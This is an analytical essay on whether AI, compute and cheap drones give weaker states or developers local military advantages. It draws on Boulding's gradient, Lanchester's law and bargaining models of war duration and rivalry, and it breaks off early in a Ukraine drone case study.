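# Whether AI and compute give lagging actors local advantages, and how that affects rivalry

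## What a local advantage is and how it is measured

A few states hold most of the world's military and economic power, and even fewer hold most of the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The side with less doesn't always lose, and losing can take years. It may be stronger where the fighting happens, better at one job, or ahead for a few months.

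AI could make such pockets of strength more common, since a cheap drone with a small chip can now do work that once took an expensive guided missile. It could also make them rarer, if whoever owns the most computing power ends up ahead at everything. The answer bears on how long wars last and how long rivalries go on. (A rivalry is a lasting contest between the same actors, and it can include several wars or none.)

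A lagging actor is a state, an armed group or an AI developer that is behind its rival in total resources, total compute or AI capability. Resources are money, people, industry and weapons. Compute is the computing power an actor has for training and running AI systems. Capability is what its best AI systems can do. An actor that is behind in one of these is not necessarily behind in the others. China has the world's second-largest economy but only 10% of the world's AI compute. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, ranks Ukraine's economy 57th in the world and estimates that it can afford to build four million drones a year. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, but neither is among the five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) that, by Epoch AI's estimate, hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

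Total resources are hard to add up. Scholars of international relations often use the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's population, industry and armed forces into one number. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, says such indices can help describe broad patterns of balancing between major powers, with mixed success, but calls it a category mistake to read them as a state's ability to impose its will. Power has many dimensions, and a state always exercises it against someone in particular. Calling an actor "lagging" in total resources therefore means only that it has less to draw on than its rival.

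A local advantage is an edge an actor holds in one place, at one task or for one period, even if that actor is weaker overall. A navy with fewer ships worldwide may still have the most ships in its home strait. An AI developer may trail on most tests but make the best model for writing code. An army may be able to counter its enemy's jamming for one spring, until the enemy changes frequencies. A local advantage is usually limited in more than one of these ways, but it can still be important. In a war over one strait, strength there matters more than total strength, at least until the rival can bring in more forces.

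### Distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the classic account of local advantage in 1962. His loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which an actor's usable power falls with distance from its base. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, redraw his diagram with two countries on a line. Each is strongest at home, and its power declines towards the other. The two are equally strong where the slopes cross, even if one has more power in total. The country with less total power has the advantage on its own side of that point.

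For example, suppose the stronger country has 900 units of force and the weaker one has 400, they are 1,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 54 units for every 100 kilometres its forces travel. The stronger country can then bring only 360 units to the weaker one's home. The two countries can bring equal force to a point about 963 kilometres from the stronger country's home, so the weaker country has the advantage only in the last 37 kilometres, which include its capital.

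A country increases the strength it can deliver at a distance faster by moving forces to a forward base than by adding to its total. If the stronger country moves its whole force to a base halfway along the line, 630 units reach the far end. To deliver 630 from home, it would need a total of 1,170. Boulding likewise argued, with many disclaimers, that stationing American forces in Europe during the Cold War was a more reasonable way to improve the American position than adding to the total.

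Kilometres may also be the wrong unit. Demarest and colleagues distinguish plain distance from cost distance (the time and money it takes to move people and things) and risk distance (how far a force can go before going further becomes reckless). A weaker side that makes the approach more dangerous, for example with cheap missiles and drones, gets much the same effect as if it had moved further away. Boulding, by contrast, thought that cheaper transport and longer-range missiles were flattening the gradient, so that distance would protect weak states less and less. Both effects can occur together, because a missile that extends one side's reach also makes it harder for the other side to come close.

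Researchers still use the gradient. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug 2010) applies it to civil wars. If the two sides fight where their projected strengths are about equal, rebels who face a powerful government should fight far from its capital, and Buhaug tested that prediction against data on where civil wars began. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) applies the gradient to a long dispute over whether equal or lopsided power is more likely to set off a military clash between states. That dispute is hard to settle without the gradient because two states can be equally strong in one region and badly mismatched in another.

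### Lanchester's square law

The gradient gives the number of units that arrive. For what happens when they meet, the usual starting point is the work of a British engineer, Frederick Lanchester. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, began from the difference between swords and guns. A swordsman fights one opponent at a time, so extra men mostly wait their turn. Riflemen can all fire at the same few targets. Each side's losses per minute then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Write W for the weaker side's numbers and S for the stronger side's, and w and s for the effectiveness of a single unit on each side:

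dW/dt = −s·S

dS/dt = −w·W

Multiplying the first equation by w·W and the second by s·S makes their right-hand sides identical. This means w·W² and s·S² shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the fight. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers. In Lanchester's own example, 1,000 men who meet 500 equally good ones destroy them and have 866 left. If those 866 then meet another 500, they win again and have 707 left. The losing side also had 1,000 men, but because they fought in two halves, they were all lost and killed only 293.

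If the country with 900 units can bring only 360 to a theatre where the weaker side has 400 of equal quality, the weaker side destroys the entire expedition and has about 174 units left, the square root of 400² − 360². To draw level with 10% fewer units, the stronger side would need each one to be about 23% more effective, because (400/360)² is about 1.23.

The stronger side still has 540 units elsewhere. If it can send 360 of them as a second wave, they defeat the weaker side's 174 survivors and have about 315 units left, so the local advantage has only delayed the stronger side's victory. If the second wave can't get there, the weaker side has won the theatre.

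Quality counts for less in this calculation than one might expect. Lanchester supposed that one man with a machine gun does the damage of 16 riflemen, and calculated that 250 gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. Matching the battalion's firepower would take only 63 gunners, but each of the 250 draws the fire that four riflemen would have shared, and so lasts a quarter as long.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examines how AI affects this trade between numbers and quality. According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the historical benchmark is Germany's Me 262 jet fighter of 1945, which was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. Three times as many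 P-51Ds would have offset that advantage, and the RAND team suspects that nine to one is about the largest quality advantage anyone can hope for against a capable opponent. By the same calculation, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 drones that were each nine times as lethal, with about 300 of the cheap ones left over.

AI makes aircraft cheaper by replacing the pilot, which removes the need for an ejection seat, life support and pilot training. The team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. If that ratio held in the example, the 950 would cost as much as 202 of the expensive aircraft, so the larger force would also be cheaper. This helps whichever side can build in bulk, which may not be the poorer side.

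### What the law leaves out

The equations have no term for terrain, supply, morale or concealment. They assume that every unit can see and reach every enemy, and that no unit runs out of ammunition or flees. Lanchester knew most of this. He set morale and training aside because he thought no equation could capture them, and he excluded small forces that are hidden or dug in. He also worked out what happens when soldiers fire at an area because they can't see individual targets. Strength then grows in direct proportion to numbers. In the example above, 400 units would beat 360 with 40 left instead of 174, and the side with 360 would draw level if its units were 1.11 times as good.

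Real battles fit the square law badly. *TDI Friday Read*, a collection of articles from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, includes a test on 628 engagements between 1904 and 1991. Christopher Lawrence, the institute's president, plotted the ratio of forces against the ratio of casualties and found mostly noise. A set of 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 looked about the same, which Lawrence counts against Lanchester's belief that concentrating forces helps more in modern war than it used to. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most armies after 1600 already had firearms, and Lanchester was contrasting modern war with fighting by sword and shield. Battles also aren't a random sample. A commander with few troops tends to fight where hills or rivers make up the difference, and that alone would weaken the link between numbers and losses.

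In the same collection, Janice Fain analyzed 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 and estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law for area fire. The estimate was −0.59, which, taken literally, means that troops become deadlier as they take losses. When Fain replaced raw numbers with scores that allowed for posture, terrain, weather and sometimes morale, the exponent rose to 0.47, within the expected range, though this method departs somewhat from Lanchester's idea. Fain suggests, very tentatively, that in attacks on fortified positions the attackers' losses followed the square law and the defenders' losses followed the linear law. The defenders could see whom they were shooting at, while the attackers knew only roughly where the fire came from.

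*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) also reports that the standard law often predicts losses at Kursk and Iwo Jima less accurately than a flat average would. Horwood, MacKay and Price found no tactical square law in data from various air campaigns, although Lanchester had expected his law to suit aerial combat about as well as naval combat. They did find a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence.

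Lanchester wrote in his book that his law applies on land "broadly, if imperfectly", although the Dupuy Institute reports that he thought his equations inapplicable there. His own description seems about right. The law explains why arriving with more units gives a disproportionate advantage in the idealized case where every unit can fire at every enemy unit, but it predicts actual battles poorly.

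Lanchester's model also fits drones poorly because it assumes a steady stream of fire, while missiles and drones come in salvos and a defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, wrote separate equations for this case. A side's losses equal the number of accurate missiles that get past its defenses, divided by the number of hits needed to knock out one unit. Suppose six ships fire first, each sending five accurate missiles at a fleet of ten ships that can each intercept two. The defenders stop 20 of the 30 missiles, and ten get through. If one hit knocks out a ship, the larger fleet is gone before it has fired. If each of the ten ships could intercept three missiles, none would get through.

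A short lead in finding the enemy can make up for smaller numbers, and a small improvement in defence can erase that advantage. Davis argues that drones now impose these conditions on armies too. Troops within reach of the enemy's drones have to spread out, and Lanchester's advice to concentrate applies only in the short window after they have suppressed those drones.

### Keeping score

Neither theory gives a running score for an actual contest. Analysts use simpler measures for that, and each has a way of misleading.

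The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. If a $1 million interceptor brings down a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 20. The ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit and how rich each side is. If the drone was headed for a $200 million radar, the interceptor was well worth the money. A defender with fifty times the attacker's budget can also keep paying 20 to 1 for a long time, although it may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money.

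A related measure compares the prices of two weapons that do the same job. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view drones, which an operator flies using video from an onboard camera. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that is 13 hits for the price of one missile, not counting the operators' time.

The loss ratio is the rival's losses divided by one's own. In the worked example, the weaker side destroyed 360 units and lost 226, a ratio of about 1.6, but it began outnumbered 2.25 to 1 overall and ended outnumbered 3.1 to 1. The loss ratio doesn't account for each side's reserves or how fast each can replace its losses, and in a long war those may matter more than the exchange itself. The figures also tend to come from the armies doing the fighting, which have reasons to distort them.

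Territory gained per loss, for example square kilometres per thousand casualties, suits wars with a front line but is useless for a war of missiles and drones across a sea. It treats all ground as equal, so a rail junction counts the same as a swamp. It also misses the progress of an army that is trying to wear its enemy down and may not want ground yet, since a front can stand still for two years and then collapse in a week.

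For AI developers, the usual measure is capability lag, the time a follower's best model takes to match what the leader's model could already do. The measured lag depends heavily on the test used, and outsiders can't date models that a developer hasn't released. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the leader's ability on some task doubles every year, a follower six months behind is at about 70% of the leader's level. If it doubles every three months, a follower six months behind is at a quarter of the leader's level.

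Advantages of time can be measured similarly, by how long the rival takes to copy or counter an innovation. It is hard to decide when that period starts and ends, because a new guidance system may work in one unit for months before the rest of the army has it, and the counter spreads just as unevenly. Copying and countering also have different consequences, since an enemy that copies a drone now has the drone as well, while one that counters it with nets or jammers has only taken the benefit away. Davis uses the name "Red Queen Effect" for this process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. On this view no military advantage lasts forever, which is plausible but doesn't settle whether a given advantage lasts six weeks or six years.

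Share of compute is the last of the common measures. Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. The measure's main flaw is that it counts a stock of chips, which is only loosely tied to who uses them and for what. Companies can rent chips they don't own, and a government's chips can sit idle. Some of the stock is also hidden. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than five times the low end.

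### Chips in weapons and chips in data centres

A country's share of compute also leaves out most of the chips that matter in drones. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its parameters on large amounts of data, happens in data centres with thousands of powerful chips. Running the trained model is called inference, and a small, cheap chip can do this if the model is small. The most useful application in a weapon is terminal guidance, where onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch to its target.

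This software is put on board because a drone is lost when its radio link is jammed, unless it can finish the job alone. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described the drones in Ukraine as mostly remotely piloted, and so completely dependent on communication with their operators.

A drone can't do this analysis on board with a data-centre chip. Davis calculates that an H100 and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms, but the drone's power would last for roughly 10 seconds of computing. That estimate looks too low, since the chip draws up to 700 watts and a common small-drone battery of around 30 watt-hours could power it for two or three minutes with the motors off. The chip is still impractical, because the drone needs its motors. Davis reports that most drones leave the analysis to a ground station, and some trail a fibre-optic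 cable that can't be jammed. Better batteries should let drones do more of the analysis on board.

The two kinds of chip spread differently. Small processors and sensors come from the consumer-electronics industry, and anyone can buy them. Davis gives the example of a satellite-navigation receiver, which costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980. Few companies make data-centre chips, which need buildings and large supplies of electricity and are subject to American export controls. A model itself is easy to move. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, though the machines needed to run it at full size are hard to move.

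An actor can lag badly in total compute and still match its rival in the chips it puts on weapons. But somebody has to train the software for those weapons, and that takes a data centre. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer who talks of feeding an AI two million hours of drone video. Jobs that need a large model, such as sifting intelligence from many sources or finding flaws in software, also favour whoever has more compute.

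### Four questions for every case

It is easy to credit AI with too much. A drone that a pilot steers by radio contains several chips and may contain no AI, and if it wins a battle the cause may be its price. An army may hold a strait because the strait is next door. Results need the same caution, since an advantage that destroys many tanks may leave the length of the war unchanged. Four questions keep these things apart:

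1. Who lags, and in what: total resources, total compute or AI capability?
2. What is the local advantage, and how large is it?
3. How much of it is due to AI, and how much to cheap hardware, geography, allies or the rival's mistakes?
4. What did it do to the length or the outcome of the contest?

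## What past wars show about the balance of power and how long conflicts last

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, including the winner. If two governments knew how a war between them would end, they could agree on that result in advance and avoid those losses. Political scientists therefore ask what prevents such a deal before a war, and what delays it once the fighting has begun. A local advantage can win better terms for the side with fewer total resources without prolonging the war. Whether it does prolong the war depends on what each side knows about the advantage and how long each expects the advantage to last.

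### The range of deals both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses a simple model to show how a deal can leave both sides better off than war. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1. The weaker side has a 30% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. War is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker side and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger. The weaker side should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.2, and the stronger side should accept any deal that leaves it more than 0.6. Both therefore do better than war under any deal that gives the weaker side between 0.2 and 0.4.

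If p is the weaker side's chance of winning, and cW and cS are the weaker and stronger sides' costs of fighting, both sides would rather settle than fight when the settlement gives the weaker side a share between p − cW and p + cS. The width of this range is cW + cS, whatever p is.

If the weaker side gains a local advantage that everyone can see and expects to last, and p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the range moves up to between 0.4 and 0.6. If the weaker side holds 0.3 of the territory, it now has a reason to threaten war, since fighting is worth 0.4 to it. But the stronger side would rather let it have 0.4 and keep 0.6 than fight for an expected 0.4. So the border moves, and there is still no reason to fight. The same reasoning applies if the two sides bargain during a war.

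Fearon's model leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its burdens, though he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. It also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this assumption isn't essential. Two states could settle the ownership of an indivisible holy site by drawing lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off than if they fought. They don't do so because the loser could refuse to hand the site over.

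### An advantage of uncertain size

A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about the odds. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting. The weaker side has a new weapon and puts its chances of winning at 55%, while its rival still believes they are 30%. The weaker side won't take less than 45% of what is in dispute, and the stronger side won't give more than 40%. No deal exists once the two estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points, the sum of both sides' losses from fighting. In Fearon's more extreme example, two sides are dividing $100, war costs each of them $20, and both are certain of winning, so each holds out for $80.

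If the weaker side says it has a new weapon, the stronger side has little reason to believe it, because the weaker side would gain from saying so even if it were false. A convincing demonstration might teach the stronger side how to counter the weapon, so the stronger side has to guess whether the weapon works. If it offers 0.45, the weaker side accepts either way, and the stronger side keeps 0.55. If it offers only 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the weapon is a bluff and gets a war worth 0.35 when the weapon works. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the weapon works, the low offer is worth 0.665 on average, more than the 0.55 from the higher offer. A sensible government would therefore make the low offer and accept a 30% risk of war.

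R. Harrison Wagner argued that battles reveal each army's strength in a way that neither side can fake. Long takes up this point in *Time Present and Time Past*, a study of war and rivalry. If Wagner is right, uncertainty about the size of one side's advantage should prolong a war until the armies have tested it. Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) analyzed 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991 and found support for the prediction that uncertainty makes wars longer.

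Uncertainty about the opponent is a poor explanation for the longest wars. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that, after a few years of civil war, the fighters on both sides usually have an accurate picture of each other. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) add in *The Armed Peace* that almost every international crisis involves uncertainty, but few become wars. Learning can also make war more likely. In the late 1930s the British government didn't know how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became surer that he was someone it would rather fight than satisfy.

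A weapon that changes every few months might prolong the uncertainty, because what an army learns about its enemy in spring may be wrong by autumn. This is a guess, because in most of the wars in these studies, weapons changed much more slowly than drone software does now.

### An advantage that is about to fade

The other explanation for long wars doesn't require uncertainty. Suppose the weaker side has a 50% chance of winning this year, and both sides know this will fall to 30% next year, when the rival has copied or countered its advantage. The prize is now an asset that yields 1 unit of value a year, such as an oil field, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it.

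If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 a year from then on. If it waits, the stronger side will soon be able to get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves the weaker side at most 0.37. The stronger side could offer the whole oil field for the first year to keep the peace, but the weaker side would still do better by fighting if it looks eight or more years ahead. The stronger side would like to promise a permanent share of 0.45, but it faces a commitment problem, because both sides know it would have no reason to keep that promise once the weaker side's advantage was gone.

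Powell reduces it to one condition. Let Δ be the change in the chance of winning and d the share of the prize that a war destroys. Between sides that care enough about the future, war breaks out if

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than 0.1. If the war destroyed a fifth of the oil field, the left side would be 0.16 and the right side 0.2, so the weaker side would wait. The condition also applies to the stronger side. If it expects the weaker side to gain a local advantage next year, it may attack now to prevent that.

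The change also has to be fast to cause a war. If the weaker side's chance of winning fell by 5 points a year for four years, no single drop would be large enough to set off a war at these costs, and the two sides could adjust the deal each year. Leventoğlu and Slantchev similarly argue that a side gaining strength can take a series of small concessions without a war. Gradual change is therefore less likely to lead to war than a sudden breakthrough that everyone expects the enemy to match within months.

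This explains why wars start better than it explains why they continue or end. A side that attacks to use a fading advantage could, in principle, win what it can and then settle. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that the commitment problem should persist unless one side has destroyed the other, yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. Something in the fighting of those wars must have made a deal possible that wasn't possible before.

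In one model of war, two sides alternate between bargaining and battle, and a side that attacks while the other holds back gains a large advantage. The threat of a long and ruinous war afterwards ought to deter a surprise attack, but neither side believes the threat because both would want to settle such a war quickly. Each battle destroys some of what is left to win. Eventually so little remains that continuing to fight is no longer tempting, the threats become believable, and the two sides can stop.

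By then both sides may regret having started. Suppose each side begins with resources worth 10, the prize is worth 4, and each battle costs each side 1. After five battles, 14 of the original 24 are left, including the prize. If they divide that equally, each gets 7, but either could have kept 10 by giving up the prize at the beginning. The model deals with the momentary advantage of striking first, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect the result to apply to other large, rapid shifts of power.

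### How long wars between states have lasted

Most interstate wars are short. Powell reports that 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Thirteen lasted three years or more, and six of those lasted at least five. The long wars were among the most destructive.

*The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) is the best-known attempt to explain why some wars last longer than others. It uses hazard analysis on 77 wars to estimate how likely an ongoing war was to end at any given moment, and how various factors changed that likelihood. Strategy, terrain and military capability mattered more than the type of government. Surprise and mobilization had little effect on average. Once the model included these factors, how long a war had already lasted did not affect how likely it was to end.

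Long repeated the analysis on 73 of the wars and found that lopsided wars were shorter, with a coefficient of −3.94 (standard error 1.28) for the balance of forces. That number makes sense if the variable is the larger side's share of the two sides' combined capabilities. A war at odds of four to one (a share of 80%) would then last about a third as long as a war between equals. Long instead describes the variable as the ratio of the larger side's capabilities to the smaller side's, but then going from two-to-one to three-to-one would cut a war's length by an absurd 98%.

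The combination of strategies was also among the strongest predictors of a war's length in Bennett and Stam's model. They expected fast-moving armoured campaigns to produce short wars and guerrilla campaigns to produce long ones. A weaker state can choose its strategy, unlike its population or steel output, and by fighting as a guerrilla force it can turn a short defeat into a long war.

The results for quality and surprise are the most relevant to local advantages, but they are weak. Bennett and Stam measured military quality by spending per soldier, and the gap between the two sides had no detectable effect on a war's length. Surprise is an advantage in time, and its estimated effect in Long's version of the model was to shorten wars slightly, but the margin of error runs from wars about a fifth as long to wars nearly three times as long. The sample of 73 wars is too small to tell whether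 either advantage affects how long wars last.

*Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009) corrected errors in the accuracy that Bennett and Stam had reported for their model, and found that the model still predicted the length of wars better than a naive guess.

### Whose strength matters

*What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) tests whether the length of a war depends on the gap in strength between the two sides, using a method biologists developed to study animal fights. A losing animal may compare itself with its opponent and leave when it realizes it is weaker, in which case a stronger winner should mean a shorter fight. Or it may fight until it has had as much as it can bear, whoever it is facing. The length of the fight should then depend mostly on the loser's own strength.

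Briffa analysed 44 wars between 1823 and 2003 that two states fought alone and one clearly won, measuring each state's strength with the Composite Index of National Capability. Wars lasted longer when the loser was stronger (p = 0.02), but also when the winner was stronger (p = 0.015). They tended to be shorter when the relative gap in strength was larger, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pattern was similar when strength was measured by the number of soldiers. Briffa concludes that losers hold out as long as they can, rather than giving up after comparing their power with the enemy's, and that winners may fight for longer than they need to.

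This result conflicts less than it seems to with Bennett and Stam, who found that the balance of forces clearly affected how long wars lasted. In both studies, wars tended to be shorter when the sides were unequal, and with only 44 wars, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Bennett and Stam also found that wars lasted longer when the two sides had more soldiers in total, which fits Briffa's result that strength on either side prolongs a war.

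Briffa's evidence does not fully support the interpretation based on it. The study tests five measures of power in three ways each, so one or two of the fifteen results might be statistically significant by chance. Contrary to the interpretation, one result showed that wars lasted longer when the gap in energy consumption was larger. Large states may also fight longer wars for reasons unrelated to when the loser gives up, such as having more territory to fight over. Finally, the study leaves out wars without a clear winner, which excludes stalemates, the cases in which a local advantage might have saved the weaker side from defeat.

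### What national totals miss

None of these studies measures strength where the fighting happens. The capability index does not account for where a country's forces are. In the earlier example, a country has 900 units but can bring only 360 to a theatre where its opponent has 400. The index would give the larger country 69% of the combined strength, and with the coefficient above, Bennett and Stam's model would predict a war about half as long as one between equals. But the two sides are nearly equal in the theatre, so the war could last about twice as long as the national totals suggest.

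The version of Bennett and Stam's data that Long used also describes each side only as it was when the war began. If an army found a way around its enemy's defences in the second year and lost that advantage in the third, the data would not show it. Where several states fought together, most of the figures describe only the leading one. Errors like these usually make a real effect look weaker, so the finding that quality and surprise mattered little is poor evidence that local advantages didn't matter.

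A new weapon can affect the length of a war in two ways. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes a weapon that makes defending easier for everyone from a head start that only one state has. The tank's effect depended on whether one side or both had mastered it. Germany gained power in the 1930s because its generals worked out how to use tanks before others did. Decades later, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces, many analysts thought the defender had the advantage on the border between them.

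If a weapon helps defenders and both sides have it, wars between equals should turn into long contests of attrition. Fearon sees this pattern in Europe between 1648 and 1789, when wars were frequent and often lasted years. From 1815 to 1914 they were rarer, shorter and more often decided in battle. But he identifies periods of strong defence by their long wars, so this history isn't independent evidence that strong defence makes wars longer. More surprisingly, he finds that wars were less frequent when attackers had the advantage, perhaps because rulers are more cautious about starting a war when they could lose the capital and not just a border province.

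### Military strength without political power

A group can be militarily strong and still have little say in how a country or region divides its wealth. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) models this mismatch. Each side has a share m of military power, which is its chance of winning a war, and a share p of political power, which is what it gets in peacetime. If neither side thinks about the future, and the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of war equals the difference between m and p.

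Suppose a rebel group has 60% of the military power and 20% of the political power. The mismatch is 40 points, and the chance of war is 40%. If the group wins an indecisive first campaign, its military share might rise to 80% and its political share only to 30%, because political power was more lopsided to begin with and changes more slowly. The mismatch grows to 50 points, so another round of war becomes more likely. If the group loses the first campaign, its shares fall to 40% and 10%, and the mismatch shrinks to 30 points. Since the group wins 60% of the time, the mismatch rises on average, but only from 40 to 42 points.

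In this model, a local victory can prolong the war because the winner's share of political power doesn't catch up with its share of military power. The model differs from Fearon's in assuming that the two sides can't quickly renegotiate who gets what. When they can, the incentive for war is much weaker, but Herrera and colleagues show that some remains because the sides can't agree in advance on how they will use power they may gain later. They give the example of Yemen's Houthis, who had long been excluded from political and economic power. The Houthis gained military strength when parts of the armed forces loyal to a former president joined them, and they went to war in 2014.

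The data cover 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011 and record whether conflicts occurred, not how long they lasted. A country's share of the pair's soldiers measures its military power, and its share of their combined GDP measures its political power. The odds that a conflict began were between 8 and 12 times as high when the mismatch between these shares was 1, meaning one country had all the soldiers and the other had all the income, as when it was 0. For a more realistic increase of 0.1, the odds rise by 23% to 28%.

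GDP is an odd proxy for political power, and Herrera and colleagues seem to accept this when they call finding a valid proxy a challenge. It is closer to a measure of a country's total resources. On that reading, they found that conflict is more common between neighbours when the poorer one has the larger army, or at least an army out of proportion to its income. The dispute data also include clashes well short of war, and they present the results as correlations, without claiming causation.

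### Why civil wars last longer

Civil wars often last for years even though the sides are usually very unequal, which is evidence against the idea that inequality makes wars short. According to Fearon's count, which Powell cites, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 (57%) lasted at least five years, and 39 (32%) lasted at least ten. Only about 8% of the interstate wars reached five years. The two lists cover different periods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

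Geography can explain part of it. A rebel group may have almost no chance of taking the capital and still be very hard to remove from its own hills, for the reason Boulding gave: the government's power falls with distance. National totals would show a hopeless mismatch, while in the hills the two sides might be about equal. (Drones may change this by letting either side strike far from home.)

Governments and rebels often fail to trade self-rule for peace, even though a stable local advantage like this should lead to such a deal. Powell's account suggests why, and he counts Fearon's explanation of long civil wars as a case of the same commitment problem. A government usually makes its best offers when it is weak, for example because of an economic crisis or a split in the army. The rebels expect it to recover, so their strong bargaining position is temporary, even though their local advantage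 may be permanent. Once the government has recovered, it can take back the self-rule it granted, and by then the rebels may have disbanded. If they expect that, they have good reason to keep fighting while the government is weak.

### Wars and rivalries

A short war can be part of a long rivalry. The 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours lasted six days, but Israel and Syria were at war again in 1973. In the 1967 war, Israel had captured the Golan Heights, which Powell mentions as an example of territory that affects the bargaining power of whoever holds it. The Second World War lasted almost six years in Europe, and France and Germany haven't fought each other since. So even if we know how a local advantage affects the length of a war, we can't infer from that how it affects the rivalry.

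Research on rivalries began with the observation that a few pairs of states account for far more than their share of international conflicts. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl, whose work Long discusses, showed in 1992 that conflicts were too concentrated in these pairs to be independent events. They and others call two states rivals if they have had at least a certain number of military disputes within a set period.

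Counting disputes is a rough method. Bennett and Stam counted those in the ten years before each war and found that the number had no effect on the war's length. Long objects that a ten-year window would treat the First World War as irrelevant to how the same countries fought the Second, and that a count gives thirty border scuffles the same weight as thirty bloody clashes. He replaced the count with a score by Mark Crescenzi and Andrew Enterline that rises with the severity of each dispute and falls during years of peace.

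With this score, rivalry did matter. Moving from the lowest level of rivalry to the highest, with everything else at typical values, made the expected war 341% longer, or more than four times as long. The estimate is imprecise. For a move from 0 to 1 on the score, the 95% margin of error runs from 1.2 to 11 times as long. The reasoning may also be circular, because the score includes the outbreak of the war whose length it is supposed to explain. Long replies that the score contains nothing about how long the fighting went on.

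Long's explanation is that earlier wars narrow the range of deals leaders can accept. In a country that has fought the same enemy before, the people who can remove a leader, whether voters or generals, want victory and will punish a compromise. In the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, from 1932 to 1935, public pressure and leaders' fear of losing office helped wreck early negotiations. In the terms of the first example, the stronger side's leader might be willing to give up 0.4 but expect to lose office for giving up more than 0.25. If the other side's leader similarly can't accept less than 0.3, no deal is acceptable to both.

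The reviewers of Long's article suggested another reason, which doesn't depend on domestic politics. States that have fought before expect to fight again, so each worries that whatever it concedes will help the enemy in the next war. Long admits that the data can't separate the two explanations. If the reviewers are right, a local advantage matters more between old rivals, because terms that let the other side keep or copy it will look dangerous for years.

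An advantage that helps the weaker side defend itself can also prolong a rivalry by making it cheaper. Powell points out that states sometimes go to war because they are tired of paying to deter each other. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half of something worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it and eliminate one of them. The winner would keep what is left and no longer need weapons, so war gives each side an expected 0.4 a year. Peace gives each 0.5 minus the yearly cost of deterrence. If deterrence costs 0.15 a year, both prefer war. If cheap weapons bring the cost down to 0.05, both prefer to keep arming, and the rivalry continues.

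## Ukraine: AI-guided drones against a larger army

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the two armies are still fighting in December 2026. Ukraine lags Russia in total resources, above all in soldiers. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that Russia's manpower advantage is usually estimated at about three to one. The two sides are closer in AI. Neither has much of the world's compute, and both put similar software on their drones.

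Ukraine has tried to make up for its shortage of soldiers with machines, mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones. Most are small aircraft with four propellers that carry an explosive and blow up when they hit their target.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses and drowns out the pilot's signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two Russian methods. Large installations disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres protect a single tank or gun. Jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to a 2025 Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article.

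Hills and buildings can also block the signal. The link can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

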